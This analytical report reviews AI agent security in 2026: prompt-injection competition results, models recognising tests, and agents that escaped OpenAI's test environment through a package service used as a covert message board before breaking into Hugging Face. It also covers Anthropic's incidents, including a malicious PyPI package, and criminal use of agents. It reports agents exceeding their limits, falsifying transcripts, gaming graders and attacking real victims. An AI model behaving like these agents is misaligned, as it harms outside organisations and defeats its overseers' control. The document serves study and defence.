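Using models from several suppliers gives only limited protection, because attacks carry over from one model to another. The sampled attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, almost never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One group of nearly identical attack texts succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The six cybersecurity agencies suggest having redundant agents verify each other's output, but these results indicate that such agents may share a weakness even when they run on different models.

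The number of attacks an agent will face is harder to establish than their success rate. Dziemian and colleagues argue that even low success rates matter because agents may process thousands of outside inputs a day, but this depends on how many of those inputs are hostile. If an agent met one competition-quality attack each week, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one succeeding in a year would be about 23% at the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and 99% at the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Laboratory work cannot establish whether agents typically meet attacks this often or not at all.

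### Newer models and the effect of defences

All 13 models are now old. Gray Swan has held further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection. The scenarios include leaking private data, destroying data and making unintended payments.

Models' resistance to attacks appears to have improved. When Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 previously successful attacks on newer models, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Claude Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it covers.

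This progress is hard to measure for two reasons. Gray Swan shares attacks with the developers of the affected models, so a newer model may do well on old attacks because its developer trained it on similar ones. Attackers also adapt, and Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier work in which defences with a reported attack success rate of zero failed against attacks tailored to them.

More capable models are not reliably safer. Across the models in the competition, the link between scores on a difficult science test and resistance to injection was weak and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Training seems to matter more, although specialised training alone was not enough. Meta built its SecAlign-70B model to resist injection, yet it and the other openly available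 models were generally more vulnerable than the Claude and GPT models. Letting a model reason before it acts may help a little. The collected attacks worked on Kimi K2 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without it.

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that better training won't be enough and that designers should limit what agents can do and keep untrusted text away from the process that chooses their actions. This agrees with the official advice on least privilege. But the competition tested models rather than these controls, so it cannot show how much a payment limit or an approval step would reduce the damage. Anthropic likewise ran its agent safety tests of Claude Opus 5.5 without the extra safeguards it uses in its products. Reflection and other developers are now sponsoring a three-week competition with large prizes for attacks on production agents, which could provide better evidence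 of how well such controls work.

Results are also hard to compare across tests because the tests differ in what attackers know, how many tries they get and what counts as success. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks specifications for rigorous attack testing second among the most cost-effective ways to improve AI security, based on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts. Some of its authors work for Irregular, which sells such testing, and the paper discloses that the company could profit from the recommendation. Common specifications would still be useful, since a buyer currently has little basis for comparing one supplier's 1% result with another's.

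### Agents as attackers

Evaluators often measure offensive ability with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The exercise is easy to score and repeat. Evaluators may also switch off a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test of Claude Mythos 5 in which UK AISI did this. Such a test measures what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards, which is more than an ordinary customer could do.

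UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers more than 30 systems. Models completed about half of apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from roughly a tenth at the start of 2024. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete tasks usually requiring more than ten years of experience.

The next jump came with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026. In June the research group Epoch AI published a review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

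Finding a flaw means locating a mistake that nobody has reported, and exploiting it means turning that mistake into a working attack. Epoch AI's findings differ between the two abilities, perhaps partly because of how each is measured. Testers can measure exploitation by giving a model a known flaw and checking whether its attack works. They can't score a search for flaws the same way because nobody has a complete list of undiscovered ones, and the number found also depends on how much software people search and how much they spend.

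Better exploitation of known flaws leaves organisations less time to install an update after a flaw becomes public, which hurts those that update slowly. Better searching for new flaws gives attackers some for which no update exists yet, although software makers can use the same ability to find and repair them first. Epoch AI's findings therefore support concern about slow updating more strongly than concern about large numbers of previously unknown flaws.

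Later models are stronger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports that the model matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across the company's internal cyber tests. It also clearly outperformed Claude Opus 5 on most of them, including tests involving the Firefox browser and open-source software. Three weeks later, Claude Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test that Anthropic reported for it, although the company saw no sign that it could develop novel offensive capabilities. In November, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) described a further improvement in finding flaws. This improvement bears on the question Epoch AI left open, but a higher test score does not establish a practical gain.

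A model's willingness to help with attacks matters as well as its ability. In Anthropic's comparison, Claude Opus 5.5, tested without its production safeguards, helped with legitimate and dual-use security work most often and refused malicious requests least often. A model can thus become harder to hijack through a stranger's email while becoming more useful to a malicious user who instructs it directly.

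Simulated networks usually lack defenders who respond to alarms, lock accounts or disconnect machines. An agent can therefore make mistakes that would raise an alarm and try again, whereas a real intruder may lose access after the first one. High scores show that a model has much of the skill an attack requires, but not that it would defeat an organisation with competent security staff. They better indicate the danger to organisations with nobody monitoring their networks, which may include many small firms and local authorities.

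More realistic tests are riskier. UK AISI gave agents internet access because real attackers have it, and in July 2026 some of them acted against real people outside the test. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations in response. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October the institute had tightened internet controls and introduced live monitoring, and could resume most of its evaluation work. These precautions protect outsiders, but restricting an agent's internet access makes it less like one a criminal would use.

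### Agents that overstep without an attacker

In November 2026, Anthropic reported how often its models exploited a deliberately weakened sandbox. According to Pogorelec, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Claude Mythos 5, which was released in June. Because the testers had left an opening, the results measure how readily a model uses access it should not have, rather than whether it could break out of a well-built sandbox.

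The fall from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be due to chance in any test of reasonable size. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% means very little, because reliably separating two such rates would take roughly 120,000 scenarios per model. A 3.1% rate still matters to a company that runs many tasks. If 100 independent tasks each carried the same 3.1% risk, the chance of at least one such action would be about 96%. Most office tasks are probably less likely to prompt such an action than a scenario designed to do so, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower, but by an unknown amount.

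These results apply to both a widely available product and a restricted one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but these address what a user asks for and may do little to prevent an agent from exceeding its permissions during a harmless task.

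A good result in one set of tests may not carry over to another. Before releasing Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic judged the model's behaviour roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model. The 39% figure for Mythos 5 appeared later, in a test of a specific kind of overstepping. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after reports of incidents during cyber evaluations.

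UK AISI's researchers examined one form of overstepping more closely by rebuilding the July evaluation as a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. An agent that correctly describes its limits may still exceed them, so deployers cannot rely on asking it whether it understands them. This is a reason to enforce limits in software outside the model.

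### Models that suspect a test

All these measurements are less informative if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. Anthropic tried to detect whether this awareness had an effect by examining the model's internal activity as well as its words. An automated judge then scored each test transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice. The blogger cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached that level, compared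 with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

Readers cannot tell from the scores whether the model's behaviour became better or worse, or by how much. As cheema argues, they need that information to decide how far to discount Anthropic's other safety results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as one of its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

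A model's suspicion that it is being tested could bias the results in either direction. The model may keep to its limits more carefully than it would at work, so the test would understate the danger. But it may also conclude that the people in the scenario are simulated and attack them more readily. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often reasoned this way and gave invalid justifications for it. They recommend that evaluators still treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure, because a model that mistakes a real person for a simulated one can do real harm.

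The same uncertainty affects comparisons between old and new models. Anthropic and UK AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested in their investigations of the July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models were aware of being evaluated. Both could have contributed, and the same doubt applies to Mythos 5.2's low rate of overstepping.

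Evaluators could compare runs in which a model suspects a test with runs in which it does not, but at a suspicion rate of 96%, only about 20 of 500 runs would be free of stated suspicion. Even if the agent kept to its limits in all 20, the true rate of overstepping in such conditions could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Those runs might also differ in other ways, such as having simpler tasks. A more informative experiment would vary how realistic a scenario appears while keeping the task and the opportunity to overstep the same.

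## Investigations of agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack the company. OpenAI and a group of outside researchers later reconstructed the events from logs and the agents' written reasoning. Anthropic then searched its own records and found three smaller cases.

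### Warnings from May to early July

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the behaviour to training runs in the spring. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task with links to files it could not open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent kept trying, and attacked an internal service that supplied agents with software packages to try to reach the internet through it, but failed. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note on the same service asking other agents to upload it. Agents that were supposed to work separately found such notes and added their own, gradually coming to use the service as a message board.

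By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the board. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.

A month later, on 26 June, agents taking a test called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package service. ExploitGym measures whether an agent can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products.

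A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route into the internal network. Even so, the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. Agents kept using the service heavily until it crashed on 4 July.

While dealing with the crash, responders found that agents had taken control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, set up a new copy and blocked the routes it knew about. It also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. But the managers responsible for incident response did not understand that agents had been exchanging messages or why this mattered. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again a few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July.

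OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. But stopping the test on 27 June would probably not have been enough to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. The agents that carried it out came from runs that started on or after 7 July, and the main model behind them had trained during the weeks when the message board and internet access were available. OpenAI would also have had to understand what the messages meant and keep the tests closed until it had checked its new barriers.

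### The break-in and its discovery

Agents escaped isolation by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package service to reach the internet. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had exposed online and posted them on a new message board. On 11 July agents used these credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to read confidential data from a production server. That afternoon they began running their own commands.

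In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access to several groups of connected machines. In total, they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They altered a private repository and proposed adding the change to Hugging Face's code, but it never went into use. They also took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base for the attack.

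Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data.

On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, where agents were again gaining administrator rights. Some of these agents ran on a different unreleased model and used keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the break-in, and the match linked the two investigations. OpenAI publicly admitted its role on 21 July.

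OpenAI therefore learned of the attack nine days after it began and 23 days after the June alert. It might have taken longer without the agents' attack on OpenAI itself, which triggered the alert. Hugging Face might still have connected the attack to OpenAI, since its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

### What OpenAI and METR could each see

OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI in late July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

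OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so only a small minority took part. But of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. Preventing agents from communicating may therefore matter almost as much as keeping them off the internet. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards.

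OpenAI limited the researchers to the period from 26 June to 13 July and agreed on seven questions with them. The scope excluded the training runs in May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned remedies. The researchers received about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They could not search OpenAI's systems directly or question the research model.

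OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text before publication. METR says that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in and that this influenced some decisions about the text, but it stands by its findings.

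The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the researchers delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. This was a weakness because the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious. The researchers saw no sign that it lied, but they could not rule this out.

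OpenAI had much fuller access, including to training records, network logs and its exchanges with Hugging Face, but it also had an interest in presenting the failure as rare and repairable. It describes the incident as an outlier that required an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. However, several researchers at OpenAI told METR that the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May, so the behaviour that led to the damage was not unusual, though the damage itself may have been.

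The two accounts are not fully independent, because METR used data that OpenAI supplied and OpenAI drew on METR's findings. Hugging Face's timeline provides a partial check on their accounts of what happened inside its systems.

OpenAI and METR appear to disagree about whether the agents falsified records. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had made the record differ from what it ran. The cases it noticed were all small trials. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. That statement comes from a passage about training, so the two findings may concern different runs. Both accounts describe attempts to deceive automated graders, not human reviewers. Even so, investigators of a future incident cannot assume that an agent's transcript is accurate and will need to check it against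 other system records.

### Why the agents attacked

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and the test's creators believe that some tasks are impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

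OpenAI and METR differ on what the agents hoped to find at Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents inferred that the platform might hold solutions to their tasks. METR argues that they mainly sought clues about how the test was graded. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the secret data that each task required as proof of success. But they believed an automated grader would read their transcripts and fail them for not using the intended flaw, and they attacked Hugging Face to get around that check. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their answers.

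METR's analysis software classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned access to the grader or information about it, 89 mentioned solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The grader was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR's researchers did not check these classifications in detail and consider the two motives hard to separate. The figures weakly support METR's explanation.

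The difference affects how developers could prevent a repeat. If the agents were only looking for answers, removing impossible tasks and keeping solutions off public platforms would take away most of their incentive to break in. If they were trying to defeat the grader, they might attack any system that seemed likely to hold information about it. In both accounts, the agents had no goal that concerned Hugging Face itself.

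Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another decided not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines but continued to use the stolen credentials. METR found that such reservations very rarely limited what agents did. This fits the finding by Järviniemi and colleagues that models may attack even when they can say that doing so would harm real people.

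A few agents acted as coordinators and assigned work to hundreds of others. Some agents persuaded others to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the group information. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool and believes they carried this habit over to improvised channels.

Training also rewarded cheating directly. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that attempts to exploit off-limits infrastructure became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. OpenAI is the only source for this important part of the explanation because METR's agreement with the company excluded training.

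### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on 25 July. It is cutting network access across its research systems and placing two independent barriers around high-risk tests. It has also extended automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning to the training and testing of its most advanced models. OpenAI believes this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible because these agents described their plans openly, but such monitoring will work less well on agents that do not.

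An earlier alert might not have stopped the attack either, since staff received one on 27 June and let the test continue. Under another new rule, which addresses that failure more directly, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

OpenAI also argues that its product safeguards would have made such an attack much less likely. In early experiments with ExploitGym, it added the standing instructions and control software from Codex, its coding agent, and the tendency to attack off-limits infrastructure fell to less than 1% of its previous level. A hundredfold reduction would have left about seven of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, and those seven would have had far less help from one another. But according to METR, a single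 agent found the exposed credentials and later the first way into Hugging Face's servers, so even a small group might have done some damage.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Anthropic found six runs, from three incidents, in which a model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

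The tests were capture-the-flag exercises that Anthropic ran with the security testing company Irregular. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In the first incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated target and attacked the real company in four runs, obtaining credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but this did not make it stop.

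In the second case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry for the programming language Python. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

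In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped when it identified the system as real and unrelated to the exercise.

Anthropic halted its cyber tests on 23 July, the day the review began, and notified the three organisations on 27 July. The earliest incident was in April. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. To prevent more incidents, Anthropic plans to monitor tests continuously and carry out stricter checks on the companies that run them.

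Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' behaviour, because its models used a connection that someone had left open by mistake and their instructions set no limits on where to look for the hidden data. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, broke through a barrier, and their instructions limited them to one specified flaw.

That description fits the third case and the start of the other two. But better network settings would not have corrected the judgement of Opus 4.7, which kept attacking a company it had identified as real, or stopped Mythos 5 from explaining away the evidence that it was online. Anthropic itself considers that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour.

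In an October opinion piece, *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026), Mario Vuksan argues that nearly all of the year's agent incidents ran through the software supply chain, the packages and services that companies build their software from. This is true of OpenAI's case and the PyPI incident. In Anthropic's other two cases, the models attacked organisations' internet-facing systems directly, so tighter control of packages would not have protected those victims.

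### A low rate and three victims

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, or 0.004%. As with repeated injection attempts, a low rate adds up over many runs. If every run independently carried this risk, a developer would have an even chance of at least one unauthorised intrusion after about 16,300 runs and a 99% chance after 100,000, and developers run tests on this scale.

A single run can also harm several outsiders, as happened when the package ran on 15 systems. In ordinary hacking, a person has to choose each target and spend time on it, whereas an agent that scans 9,000 targets can break in if just one is poorly defended.

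The average rate of one intrusion in 23,500 runs hides large differences between tests. Four of the six runs came from one exercise, where the fictional company happened to share a name with a real one. Repeating that exercise with an open internet connection would probably cause intrusions far more often, while a properly sealed exercise would cause almost none. A list of the exercises that were connected to the internet is therefore more useful to a developer than the average.

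OpenAI's rate was much higher. Even if the company launched 100,000 agents, the 700 that joined the attack would be 0.7%, more than 150 times Anthropic's figure. But once one agent had found a way into Hugging Face, it shared the method with hundreds of others, so the incident is better understood as one large failure than as 700 separate ones.

Neither rate applies to ordinary work, because the developers had told these agents to carry out attacks and had switched off safeguards that their customers' agents have. Most of OpenAI's attacking agents also ran on a model that the company never meant to release. The rate in ordinary use is probably lower, but ordinary use involves far more tasks. As a hypothetical example, a rate one hundredth of Anthropic's would still lead to about four intrusions a day at a service handling ten million agent tasks daily.

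Investigators also study only the cases that someone notices. Anthropic began searching because OpenAI had disclosed its incident, and two of the victims had noticed nothing. These investigations establish that agents broke into real organisations without being instructed to, and show in some detail how people failed to prevent it. To estimate how often agents do this in normal use, researchers would need to review transcripts from deployed agents in a similar way, including many in which nothing appeared to go wrong.

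### Ten practices for agents that exceed their instructions

In October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary practices for handling such incidents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test sandboxes. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes that it emphasises unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. The agents in both the OpenAI and Anthropic cases fit that description.

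NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits, even if no outsider is affected. By this definition, OpenAI already had a control incident by 26 June, when agents took over the package service, before they reached Hugging Face. The definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection, because the agent is then following an attacker's instructions. Anthropic's cases are harder to classify because the company had told its models to break into a system and had not stated any limits, but the agencies also count breaches of implicit limits.

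The table compares the ten practices with the events at OpenAI.

| Practice | Events at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Agents shared a login and a package service, through which they communicated and reached the internet |
| 2. Staff and organisational readiness | On-call staff allowed the test to continue on 27 June |
| 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity | Tools raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, but OpenAI did not notice the break-in of 11 to 13 July as it happened |
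| 4. Checking and securing the monitors | On 19 July agents obtained credentials belonging to a security monitoring tool |
| 5. Collecting and analysing evidence | OpenAI preserved the package service's files on 5 July, but managers missed the significance of the messages |
| 6. Limiting and shutting down the activity | OpenAI began to shut down ExploitGym on 19 July, 22 days after the June alert |
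| 7. Verifying containment before resuming | Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were online again early the next day |
| 8. Coordinating with affected parties | OpenAI told JFrog about the first flaw on 6 July and contacted Hugging Face with evidence on 20 July |
| 9. Notifying government | OpenAI's technical report mentions no such notice, which does not establish that it gave none |
| 10. Sharing information publicly | OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July and later published its technical report |

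The second and seventh practices would probably have made the most difference. In the second, the agencies advise organisations to set clear criteria for recognising incidents and scoring their severity, and to rehearse their response. With such criteria, the on-call staff would not have had to decide for themselves whether to stop because agents had turned a package service into a message board. The seventh would have required OpenAI to look for other ways out of the test environment before reopening it. OpenAI blocked the flaw it had discovered, but the agents found others.

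Several recommendations under the first practice also closely match the failures. The agencies want organisations to restrict communication between agents, allow connections only to approved addresses and assume that agents will find and exploit mistakes in the setup. They also recommend telling agents exactly what their task covers. Anthropic acknowledges that this might have helped in its tests, but OpenAI's agents ignored clear instructions.

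The agencies wrote the practices three months after the events, so the close match is not surprising. It shows that the advice covers the known failures, but not how well it would work against agents that fail in other ways. Some of the measures would also slow developers' work. If OpenAI had paused all cyber tests until it had checked every possible exit, for example, it would have delayed the research it uses to decide which safeguards a new model needs. After July that delay looks reasonable, but the practices are voluntary, and a developer in a close race with competitors may decide otherwise.

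### What victims can expect

The most prominent criticism is that the practices help the organisations that cause incidents more than those that suffer them. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed.

The July events partly support this criticism. Hugging Face had to detect the attack, contain it and begin investigating a week before OpenAI provided any evidence about the source. The victims in Anthropic's case were in a worse position, because at least two of them had not noticed the attack and could do nothing until Anthropic contacted them. Only the eighth of the ten practices deals mainly with affected parties, though the second also recommends that developers set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. Such a channel is useful to a victim that knows whose agent attacked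 it, but Hugging Face did not know this at first.

One answer is that guidance written for developers cannot also be a manual for everyone those developers might harm. Victims need what they would need in any other intrusion, such as good logs and the ability to replace stolen credentials quickly. CISA has begun to address victims separately. On 3 December, the day Parnes's article appeared, Eddy (2026) reported on new guidance for defenders in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*.

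This answer is only partly convincing, because an intrusion by a developer's test agent differs from a crime in ways that matter to the victim. The developer can be identified and may hold a complete record of what the agent took. It has reasons to cooperate, but its lawyers may want to limit what it admits. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, asks companies whether their response plans cover a break-in caused by a supplier's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they owe their own customers. It also asks whether they could switch to another AI model if their supplier's model refused to process evidence of the attack, as happened to Hugging Face during its forensic work.

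A stronger rule would give victims a right to prompt notice and to the relevant records. Anthropic notified the organisations three days after it identified the incidents, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials, so a notification deadline alone would have changed little. The longer delays came earlier, when neither company was examining its agents' activity closely enough to know that there were victims.

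NIST's November 2026 bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, lists sharing information about incidents as future work. NIST also plans to clarify how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility. Hugging Face was none of these in OpenAI's test, so this work will help organisations in its position only if NIST extends it to outside parties.

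## Recorded use of agents by criminals and states

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had been told to take a test. In other cases, people deliberately used agents for crime or espionage. Evidence about these cases comes mainly from threat intelligence, in which analysts use the traces an attacker leaves to work out what happened and who was responsible.

### Who sees which part of an attack

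The model provider has the attacker's instructions, the model's replies and any tool output the agent read. The victim has login records, altered files and compromised machines. A government can compare the case with earlier ones, demand records from companies and use secret intelligence.

Accounts from AI providers, victims and governments are all incomplete. The provider can't see what the attacker does by hand or with another company's model, and it may not know whether a break-in that the agent reports succeeded. The victim may see 500 login attempts but be unable to tell whether a person, a script or an agent made them. A government may have the most complete information, but it often publishes its conclusion without the evidence.

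The AI provider is in the best position to establish that an attacker used AI. Outsiders have to rely on indirect signs, which prove little. For example, a fast attack could also come from an ordinary script.

Analysts first link operations that share servers, malware, targets or working habits, and give the actor behind them a label. Anthropic's labels begin with GTG, for "Generative Threat Group". Analysts may then link the actor to a state through its language, choice of targets or resemblance to known operations. They can be confident that one actor carried out several attacks and still be unsure who employs it.

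Agents make it harder to identify who is behind an attack in two ways, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). Technical sophistication used to suggest a well-funded state group, but one person with an agent can now match it. Attackers also steal API keys, the codes that give a program access to a paid AI service, so their activity appears under an innocent customer's account.

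Attackers reveal things to a model that they would hide from a victim. Anthropic learned that one member of a Chinese-speaking group was interviewing for an offensive hacking job, and that a Russian-speaking criminal wanted access to an unreleased Claude model. It probably learned both from their use of Claude.

### The November 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

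The operators first entered a target. Their software split the attack into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude Code. Each task looked like routine security work, and the operators claimed to be testing defences for legitimate cybersecurity firms. The agents mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. People decided when to move from searching to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords to go further into a network, and which data to take.

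Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic based this estimate on the number and speed of requests and the pattern of activity. The model also took in far more data than it wrote, which suggests it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a reader.

The estimate depends heavily on what one counts. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours to find and exploit a weakness, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. If the shortest human times went with the shortest Claude times, and the longest with the longest, people accounted for only 3% to 5% of the total time in both examples. But Anthropic could see only the use of Claude, so any planning or hacking that people did elsewhere would raise the human share.

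Security researchers outside Anthropic criticised the report for giving them little to check. It contains no server addresses, malware signatures or similar traces that other organisations could search for in their own records. It also doesn't name the victims or explain why Anthropic believes a state was responsible. These are serious gaps, and readers have to take the company's word for the attribution to China.

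Critics also pointed out that the attackers used mostly free, widely available hacking tools. This is a weaker objection, because Anthropic reported it too and said the novelty was in how the agents coordinated the tools. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude often exaggerated its results, claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its findings. The report is good evidence that agents did much of the work in a real campaign, but it does not justify treating 80% to 90% as a precise measurement.

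### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes technical traces for several cases, which makes it easier to check than the earlier report. Anthropic chose the cases for being notable or new, so they cannot show how common such attacks are. WDBO, a US broadcaster, noted that Anthropic was planning a stock market listing at the time. The planned listing gave the company reasons both to appear vigilant and to play down the misuse of its product.

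The table summarises the main cyber cases.

| Operation | Suspected actor | What people did | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian speakers whose methods and targets fit state espionage | Chose targets and adjusted the automated workflows | Stole email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 identity records |
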